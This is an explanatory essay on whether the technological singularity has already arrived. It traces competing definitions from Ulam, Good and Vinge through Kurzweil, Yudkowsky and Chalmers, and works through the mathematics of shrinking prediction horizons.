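# Has the technological singularity already arrived, or must a first superintelligence come before it?

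## What the question asks, and where its two definitions come from

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history at which technology changes the world so fast and deeply that human life stops following the patterns people know. On 22 July 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote "We are in the Singularity". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same in a podcast released three days later. Reporters then asked researchers, most of whom disagreed, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

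Much of this disagreement is about language. Shivam (2026), in *AI singularity explained*, called Altman's remark a claim about a word rather than about any new capability. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) said that the debate has no shared definition. Some people use "singularity" to mean the point past which nobody can usefully predict the future (the prediction definition). Others mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, or the change which that creation sets off (the superintelligence definition). A first superintelligence has to exist before anyone can announce the singularity under the superintelligence definition, but not under the prediction definition, since other things might make the future unpredictable first.

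### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across essentially all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that could replace any competent engineer, lawyer or physicist would be an AGI, but to be a superintelligence it would have to greatly outperform the best of them. A chess program that beats every living player is neither, because it surpasses humans only at chess.

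Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then builds better AI still, with little or no human direction. The condition about human direction matters most, since engineers have used computers to design computers for decades without anyone calling it a singularity. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement could occur without an intelligence explosion if each round of improvement yielded less than the one before.

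The usual account follows an order that the definitions don't require and that not all of the founding texts describe: people build an AGI, the AGI takes over AI research, its successors improve faster and faster, and the process ends in a superintelligence. Shivam accordingly treats AGI as a milestone that could precede the singularity, and recursive self-improvement as a threshold that somebody could in principle check.

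### Von Neumann, as Ulam remembered him

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam writes that these seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

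That sentence is the only record of the remark. Ulam uses no quotation marks, so a reader cannot tell whether the word "singularity" was von Neumann's or his own. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann had been working on automata and the nervous system. The singularity it describes is the point at which change has become so fast that the familiar human way of life cannot go on.

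Strictly read, the sentence contains nothing about prediction either. Later writers added that idea. For example, Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) credits von Neumann with the concept and explains it as the point where technology's course becomes impossible to predict or control.

The mathematics does lend that gloss some support. An essential singularity of a function is a point near which the function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, and so settles towards none. On the following page, moreover, Ulam describes how von Neumann thought about politics. His detailed knowledge of history shaped his view of future events through "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique for extending a function beyond the region where a mathematician first defined it. An extension of that kind fails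 when its path runs into a singularity. So two mathematicians who spoke of history approaching one may well have meant that extrapolation from the past would stop working there. Ulam does not draw the connection himself, and the reading stays a guess. (He does report how the method performed. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach of the Second World War were, he says, "amazingly correct", while the calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.)

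### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote about a machine but not a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he developed from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he dates the first draft to April 1963 and the amended version to May 1964. Good opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine".

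Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people could. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

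Good's defining event is the creation of an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine must surpass "any man however clever" in "all" intellectual activities, which puts it near Bostrom's superintelligence and well above AGI. Good mentions unpredictability only in passing. Ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, he remarks, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He attributes his ignorance to the designers' intelligence and does not offer it as a way to recognise the explosion.

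### Vinge in 1983

Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He also won the Hugo Award for his science fiction, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*. By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983, the magazine *Omni* published his piece of about 900 words on the subject, which he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

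The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes the central passage from Vinge, which begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge writes that once they exist, history will have reached a kind of singularity, as impenetrable to us as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole, and people will no longer be able to make sense of the world. The term is now borrowed from physics. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking's description of the centre of a black hole as the place where the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down".

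The *Omni* piece therefore contains both definitions: the greater intelligences come first, and the impenetrability follows from them. Vinge believes the singularity already troubles a number of science-fiction writers, because it rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. In his view, a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

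### The essay of 1993

Ten years later Vinge made the case at length in a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Both sides of the present dispute quote the paper, usually one line at a time, so the order of its argument is worth following.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes a change that he compares to the rise of human life on Earth. He says its "precise cause" is "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence". He sees four ways this might happen.

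- Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The interface between people and computers may become so intimate that one could reasonably count the users as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

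Vinge's definition requires a superhuman intelligence, but that intelligence need not be a machine. Only one of his four routes is an AI project in the ordinary sense. He called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He wrote that the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He also suggested entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, and supposed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

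The first three routes depend largely on better computers, and computers had been improving along a remarkably steady curve. Vinge inferred from that trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The "event" is the creation of that intelligence, and he gives no separate date for the failure of prediction.

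Vinge predicts that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He compares this to evolution. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as different from humans as humans are from the lower animals.

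Vinge introduces the name only at this point. He thinks it is fair to call this event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". (His revision for the *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), has "our old models".) In context, Vinge is explaining why the name fits an event whose cause he has already identified, though the line sounds like the prediction definition when read alone.

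The wording is still somewhat ambiguous. "This event" could refer to the creation of the first superhuman mind or to the whole upheaval that follows it. Vinge also identifies the "essence" of the singularity first as superhumanity and later as the "intellectual runaway". A mind slightly brighter than any human that led to nothing further would count as the singularity under the first description but not the second. The superintelligence definition therefore has to allow that the singularity either is the creation of a superhuman mind or begins with it.

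Vinge twice discussed the prediction definition, in the form he took von Neumann to have given it, and both times said that it left out the main thing. In one discussion, he quotes Ulam's sentence and observes that von Neumann uses the term but "is still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". He adds in brackets, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he says, we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said he understood von Neumann's idea to be that technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, and that "that much is like what I was saying". But to him, the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human.

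He also described what a world without a singularity would look like. It could come about if minds cannot run on machines, or if single neurons do far more computing than most people suppose. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it. People would have some very powerful equipment, but nothing would ever "wake up". They would probably remember the period as a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress". Under Vinge's definition, no amount of advanced technology counts as a singularity unless a greater mind is behind it.

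His two grades of superhumanity complicate the threshold further. A mind like ours running a million times faster would have what he calls weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity is a difference in the kind of mind, and he admits it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

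### The symptoms of approach

Vinge expected warning signs of the singularity. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had already met "an opaque wall across the future", and he thought people in other creative trades would meet it too. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite, so that the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace.

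Several of these signs look familiar in 2026, but they are weak evidence that the singularity has happened, because they can be present for more than thirty years beforehand. Vinge believed that he could already see them in 1993. He cited symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design as tools that had freed people from most low-level drudgery. He also judged that ideas had taken decades to spread through the culture when he began writing, but by then took more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In the symposium text he describes the unemployment as something "we are seeing", which the magazine version changes to "we will see".

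He described the arrival itself quite differently. He thought it would probably occur faster than any earlier technical revolution, because it involves a runaway, and that the event that set it off would likely be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two) after that".

### Kurzweil's curve

The version that reached the most people is gentler and includes predicted dates. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, defined the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and the singularity, as a merging of human and machine intelligence, at about 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

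This is accelerating change, which treats the singularity as the steep part of a long and fairly predictable curve of technical progress. It fits neither of the two definitions well. Kurzweil expects a machine that equals people some sixteen years before the singularity, so the creation of any one mind is only a step toward it. He also gives dates four decades ahead, so he is hardly claiming that the future has become unpredictable. In the same years, Vinge used the word for a break in the curve, while Kurzweil used it for the curve's continuation.

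### Yudkowsky's three schools

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that people were mashing these meanings up into "Singularity paste". On the institute's blog, he distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim (Yudkowsky 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates listed |
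|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies, including AI, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from the past | Only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman one will do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
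| Intelligence Explosion | Minds smarter than people will use their intelligence to make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the Event Horizon claim that nobody can outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion claim that progress would by then run at the speed of transistors and outpace Moore's law.

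Yudkowsky's scheme is useful, and it has probably helped establish the habit of citing Vinge for unpredictability. Yudkowsky places him under Event Horizon and calls that thesis the original meaning of "singularity". But the label fits Vinge's text poorly. Vinge expected unpredictability to follow from superhuman intelligence, and he declined to call rapid progress a singularity if it lacked such an intelligence. Yudkowsky's summary of the core claim keeps this order, with improved intelligence first and strangeness after it, but his label and his strong claim emphasize prediction.

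The strong claim also goes further than Vinge did. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the name by analogy with mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules profoundly change, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". That is a much weaker claim than absolute unpredictability. In the same notes, he listed several possible comparisons, including the idea, with a reference to Ulam, that progress may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid. He thought the closest was perhaps the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom.

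### Three questions inside "has it arrived?"

Comparing the texts shows that the question Musk and Altman answered in July 2026 contains three questions, and a person can settle any one of them without settling the others.

The two definitions would usually lead to the same answer if Vinge was right that the creation of a superhuman mind is what would make prediction fail, but they would differ in unusual cases. If millions of ordinary AI systems, none of them cleverer than a good engineer, made the economy too turbulent to forecast, that would be a singularity under the prediction definition but not under Vinge's. If a company instead built a superintelligence, used it sparingly, and life went on much as forecasters expected for ten years, that would be a singularity only under Vinge's definition, at least for anyone who takes the creation itself as the event. Some current definitions require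 both conditions. Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand, told TechCentral that the term often refers to a point at which AI systems improve themselves so rapidly that progress becomes difficult to predict, understand or control.

The definitions differ on whether the singularity is a moment or a period. Musk's and Altman's phrasing implies a period, since nobody can be "in" a moment. Kurzweil also defines it as a period. Vinge's 1993 essay mostly does not, but by 2005 he treated the question as open. He said a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, while a soft takeoff would take years, "perhaps even with the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate". He hoped for a soft takeoff, and he listed Kurzweil among the writers who had described one. In a soft takeoff, informed people could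 disagree about whether the singularity had started even if none of them were wrong about the facts.

"Begun" could refer to the singularity's cause or to its effects. Automated jobs and the pace of new results are effects, and they can have other causes. The cause would be AI systems designing their successors without human direction, which might happen for some time before the effects became large. Vinge distinguished the two in 1993, when he thought the symptoms were already visible but said he would be surprised to see the event itself within the next twelve years.

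## The singularity as a limit on prediction

People who define the singularity as a limit on prediction mean at least three different things. Some hold that nobody can foresee anything about a world containing minds greater than ours. Others mean that forecasts now go wrong sooner than they used to. Still others mean only that people in any century can foresee events only up to some point in the future. These claims imply very different dates for the singularity, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

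### Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

The strong claim of the Event Horizon school is that only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's later writing on AI, explains why a weaker chess player cannot predict a stronger one's every move. If you could tell exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as Deep Blue does. Anyone who wants to write a superhuman chess program therefore has to give up predicting its exact moves without a machine's help.

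A programmer who can't predict a chess program's moves may still be able to predict the result of the game. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that people knew Deep Blue would try to steer the game towards positions it ranked highly, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. The term, named after Vinge, describes the state of mind of an observer who becomes less sure what a program will do next and more sure how the game will end as the program gets stronger. The version on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, adds that this rules out the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

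Chess players even put numbers on such forecasts. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the available points, and nobody needs to foresee a single move to work that out. (Deep Blue also shows how little follows from unpredictable moves. The best players have been unable to anticipate the best programs for decades, and outside chess this has mattered very little.)

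The chess reply assumes that we know what the program is trying to achieve and what it can affect, and we might not know either about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2015) describes the second problem in *Cognitive uncontainability*. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world because he knows that it won't act outside the game. If a superintelligence acted in the wider world, there would be no larger, better-understood domain around it.

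So how much we could predict about a superintelligence depends heavily on what we knew about its goals. If we knew them, we could expect it to achieve them by means nobody had thought of. If we didn't, we could still rule out whatever physics forbids and expect the result to look like the work of a very capable designer, but we could say little about what the design was for. There would be a great deal we couldn't predict, but we could still predict much more than the absolute claim allows.

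Some of the claim's appeal probably comes from treating prediction and understanding as the same thing. Shanahan (2012), writing in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, recalls Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him, and asks how much more inscrutable a mind well beyond the human level would be. Yet zoologists can predict lions' behavior fairly well. People may also understand a superhuman system in some areas and not in others. David Manheim notes that people can more or less follow the games of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. He is less sure about move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo famously played in 2016. Go experts might never understand the move in their own terms, or they might only have needed to rethink how they understood the game.

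### The debate of 1998

Vinge's readers argued about this in 1998, largely on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would let people outgrow human limits. The economist Robin Hanson pressed hardest for precise claims.

In July of that year, Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, questioned a member who thought that the world after the singularity was unpredictable. He asked whether forecasts of 2098 made in 1998 would be no more accurate, on average, than those made in 1898. "Essentially, yes", the member answered, since only what breaks the laws of physics could safely be excluded. Hanson replied that a forecaster can be more accurate without safely excluding anything, by putting higher probabilities on the right things. His question is a good test of the absolute claim, because anyone who makes that claim must also accept that everything people learned in the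 twentieth century about genes, computers and nuclear weapons is worthless for thinking about the end of the twenty-first.

In a further exchange that month, Hanson asked whether posthumans (the minds that would succeed ours) were incomprehensible by definition. His opponent said they were, because if he could predict a posthuman's actions, it would be no different from "a wind-up toy". This makes the claim impossible to refute, but it also means that the claim is not about any machine somebody might build. A system could outperform every human at everything and still not count as posthuman if somebody correctly guessed what it would do.

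The main discussion came in September, when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) took up an analogy popular on the list, that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Hal Finney, a programmer, thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand us proves little. But they do have a working model of their surroundings, and the fair question is whether that model copes with humans in its own terms. It often does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which protects it from some people who would have caught it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. Finney concluded that we might predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming anywhere near posthuman thought.

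This conclusion is modest, perhaps more so than Finney intended. A cockroach may predict a household's routine but not the arrival of an exterminator. If people could predict a superintelligence only that well, the absolute claim that it is unpredictable would be false, but they would still be in serious trouble.

Hanson went further, arguing in Vinge's summary that a creature that has reached the human level of cognition can understand higher levels too, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. On this view, goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, and no similar gap separates us from higher minds. Vinge admitted, in written replies to his commentators, that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the unknowability claim, but a more level-headed view had become increasingly plausible to him over the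 previous five or ten years. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's but was supported by a vast amount of unconscious processing, so that it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

Vinge defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found this hard to object to, and said Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson thought they really disagreed about timing. He believed most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine if they kept improving their technology for a billion years, whereas Vinge thought the same change was likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

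Nobody in the debate had any evidence about superhuman minds. In the last of the selected messages, Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin, and that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible. But the person most often cited for this claim in its absolute form declined to insist on it when his readers pressed him.

The claim also does not support the view that the singularity has come before superintelligence, since its only basis for expecting prediction to fail is that a superhuman mind will be making the decisions.

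### A prediction horizon that shrinks

A second reading of the prediction definition does not refer to superhuman minds. Every forecaster has a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead they can forecast a given quantity without being wrong by more than a chosen factor. The singularity would then be the time when this horizon becomes too short to be useful.

An invented example shows how the distance can shrink. Suppose that some quantity, such as the computing power a dollar buys, grows by repeated doubling, and that forecasters know only that the doubling time lies somewhere between a fast value F and a slow value S. After a time t, the high forecast has grown by a factor of 2^(t/F) and the low forecast by 2^(t/S). The ratio between them is

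2^(t/F − t/S).

To find out when the two forecasts differ by a factor k, set this ratio equal to k and solve for t:

t = log₂(k) × F × S / (S − F).

If the doubling time lies between 18 and 24 months, then F × S / (S − F) is 18 × 24 / 6, or 72 months. For a tenfold gap, log₂(10) is about 3.32, so t is about 239 months, or 20 years. If the doubling time lies between 4 and 7 months, the same calculation gives 28 / 3 × 3.32, or about 31 months. In this example, the prediction horizon falls from about 20 years to about two and a half without a superintelligence.

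Between these cases, growth became faster and the range of doubling times became proportionally wider. The middle row of the table separates these two changes by keeping the slow doubling time a third longer than the fast one, as in the top row.

| Doubling time (illustrative) | Forecasts differ twofold after | Tenfold after | A hundredfold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 months | 6 years | 20 years | 40 years |
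| 4 to 5⅓ months | 16 months | 53 months | 106 months |
| 4 to 7 months | 9 months | 31 months | 62 months |

Most of the drop in the tenfold prediction horizon comes from speed alone, which cuts it from 239 months to 53, exactly in proportion to the faster doubling. The wider uncertainty then cuts it to 31. People can reduce that uncertainty by measuring the doubling time better, which in this example would lengthen the horizon by nearly two years without slowing the doubling.

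At the end of those 31 months, one forecaster expects growth of about 215-fold and the other about 22-fold. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but both expect enormous growth. Whether this counts as a failure of prediction depends on the forecast's purpose. It is probably good enough for deciding whether to take the technology seriously and useless for deciding how many power stations to build.

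Prediction horizons also exist in places where nobody would speak of a singularity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through the case of a pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply an error by about 240 million, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than that, so nobody can predict its motion for more than about twelve bounces. A superintelligence couldn't either. (Anyone can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the table.)

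A limit on prediction therefore depends on the system and how much accuracy someone demands, and it may have nothing to do with whether a greater mind is present. So under this reading, the singularity can come before superintelligence.

Dating the singularity this way requires three choices. The first is which quantity to predict, because the price of computing, the number of people employed as lawyers and the population of France all have different prediction horizons. The second is how accurate the prediction must be. The table shows that allowing a hundredfold gap instead of a twofold one makes the horizon more than six times as long. The third is how short the horizon must be to count as a singularity. The formula doesn't set this threshold, because t shrinks as growth speeds up but stays above zero for every positive doubling time, so there is no point at which prediction suddenly stops.

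The least arbitrary threshold is probably the time a decision takes to produce its intended result. A student choosing a four-year degree needs to predict at least four years ahead, and a government planning a power station needs to predict further. On the figures in the bottom row, the student would already be past the singularity if a tenfold error ruined the plan, while a shopkeeper ordering next month's stock would not be. This threshold is useful, but it dates the singularity differently for different decisions. To check the claim "We are in the singularity", a listener would need to know which decision it refers to and how large an error would ruin the plan.

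### A limit that moves with the observer

The student and the shopkeeper point towards the loosest reading, on which a singularity is the limit of what a particular person can foresee. In *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) replied to another member of the Extropians list, who had defined the singularity as the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless. He said this definition made the singularity "observer-moment relative", meaning that it depended on who was looking and when. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if change had accelerated immensely and computing power had exploded. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion itself.

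Others on the list drew opposite conclusions about the date from much the same idea. Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity always remains in the future, because people become more capable as they approach it and can therefore see further ahead. He added that some people alive in 1998 would find the civilisation growing up on the internet incomprehensible, and that to them, its members were already past the singularity. Damien Sullivan thought the singularity had already happened in terms of superhuman achievements, because language, money, writing and law allow firms to make things that no single person can understand, such as a Boeing 747. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had placed one version of the singularity centuries in the past.

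They could all be right, since they chose different observers and asked for different kinds of foresight. Every generation has had a limit on what it could predict. A farmer in 1700 could not have predicted the world of 1900, which we can describe in detail because we live after it. If such a limit is enough for a singularity, then the singularity had already arrived for the farmer, and it has arrived for somebody at every date since.

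Vinge accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. But he kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" suggested past technological changes, which the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb. He expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted that a person who crossed such a boundary would still be the same person. He wrote that a child in some sense contains the embryo it grew from, yet nobody would describe the change as the embryo seeing over a horizon. Both reasons depend on superhuman intelligence, without which he had no argument that the coming limit would differ from earlier ones.

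It is tempting to answer that our own position is special because progress now looks so steep. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, explained to Live Science why this doesn't work. From anywhere on an exponential curve, he said, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". The algebra is short. Let a quantity start at x₀ and double every T years, so that its size at time t is

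x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T).

Now compare its size at any date with its size d years later:

x(t + d) / x(t) = 2^((t + d)/T) / 2^(t/T) = 2^(d/T).

The date t has cancelled out. If T is two years, the next decade brings a 32-fold increase, whether it begins in 1960 or in 2026. People at either date had about 3% as much ten years earlier and can expect 32 times as much ten years later. Because this comparison is the same at every date, they can't use it to work out where they are on the curve.

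Seth also said that we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. In his view it has to be "good at everything and change everything", which people could check afterwards. If the singularity were only a steep part of a perfect exponential, hindsight wouldn't help, because no point on such a curve is special.

His argument also holds only if the doubling time stays the same. If it fell from 18 months to 4, growth over a year would rise from about 1.6-fold to 8-fold, and people could see that change in the data without hindsight. His argument therefore rebuts claims based only on the steepness of the curve, but not claims based on a measured shortening of the doubling time.

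In 2026 Bostrom used the image of a horizon again, this time to explain why it may be impossible to know exactly when we cross into the singularity. In a Business Insider interview quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares the crossing to falling into a black hole. At some point the traveller will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever from the rest of the universe, though everything will still seem the same to the traveller.

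Bostrom's comparison of the singularity to an event horizon is physically sound. Nothing that crosses an event horizon can get back out, and someone falling into a large enough black hole would feel nothing unusual at the crossing. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that the singularity is merely relative to the observer, because there is a fact about whether the traveller has crossed, even if the traveller can't tell. The traveller also loses the ability to go back, not the ability to foresee what comes next. The comparison therefore describes a point of no return that people might pass without noticing, which is a reason to distrust confident claims either that the singularity has happened or that it hasn't.

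In July 1998, Hanson argued that a singularity requires a special time such that forecasts made before it about dates after it are harder than the usual difficulty of predicting distant dates would explain. The "opaque wall" in Vinge's 1993 essay would be such a time, but a steady exponential has none. One could look for such a time by comparing forecasts that reach equally far ahead, to see whether those that cross the proposed date do markedly worse than those that don't. Hanson's opponent answered that the range of possible developments "suddenly explodes", which restates the claim without giving a reason for it.

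### What the definition is good for

Despite these difficulties, the prediction definition has the advantage of focusing on what matters to people who have to plan. A legislature writing a law about AI has to know whether the law will still fit the technology when it takes effect. It may be unable to predict this whether or not any system has passed some threshold of intelligence.

The definition also avoids having to measure intelligence, which may not be possible in the way the superintelligence definition seems to require. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, say that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. A forecast is easier to check, because anyone can later compare its number and date with what happened.

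In his 1998 replies, Vinge said that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had meant by "singularity". He had in mind a point where a more complicated model has to replace a simple one, which doesn't imply that the more complicated model is beyond us.

The definition's main merit is its use to planners, which it loses if people treat the limit on prediction as a reason to stop trying to predict. Bostrom feared in 1997 that the definition would close our minds, and reported that Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had given the same warning in a speech. Vinge, who did as much as anyone to make the future sound unknowable, said that he liked speculating about superhumans anyway, and that if the takeoff was soft, doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

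## Why the creation of superintelligence is usually taken as the defining event

Philosophers usually use "singularity" to mean the creation of a mind greater than any human's, or the intelligence explosion they expect such a mind to start. They took this usage largely from I. J. Good, whose few sentences on the ultraintelligent machine contain an argument that people can analyze and test.

### Good's argument in steps

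Good left one step unstated. With that step added as number 4, his argument runs as follows.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, and it or its owners put that skill to use.
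5. Machine intelligence therefore climbs from one generation to the next and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Few people would dispute that designing machines takes intellect. Good also forecast that somebody would build the first superintelligent machine. He got the date wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why a machine that designs better than any human could improve on its own design. If people designed the first such machine, then it is one of the machines that people can design. A machine that can improve on everything people can design can therefore improve on itself.

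Good's argument that a superintelligent machine could design its own successor assumes that outdoing any one person is enough. He compared his machine with "any man however clever", but it takes large teams of engineers to build an advanced AI system. A machine that outdid each of those engineers working alone might not outdo all of them working together, and then it couldn't yet design its successor. Its owners could probably solve this by running many copies of it. Still, the first greater-than-human mind and the start of an intelligence explosion could come at different times.

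### Chalmers's version

Chalmers separates stages that Good ran together. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (A critic who heard him give the argument as a talk complained, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, that he refused to define any of these terms. The paper does define them, though nobody knows how to measure the distance from a mouse to a human and mark it off again above us.)

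The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Somebody will build AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone who expects nothing dramatic to happen overnight can accept the whole argument. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at more than one half.

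Chalmers gives two reasons to think people can build AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument from emulation fails if something nonphysical affects what the brain does and no machine can imitate it. The argument from evolution fails if human intelligence took an extraordinary amount of luck. Chalmers thinks both arguments hold up, but he doesn't claim to have proved either.

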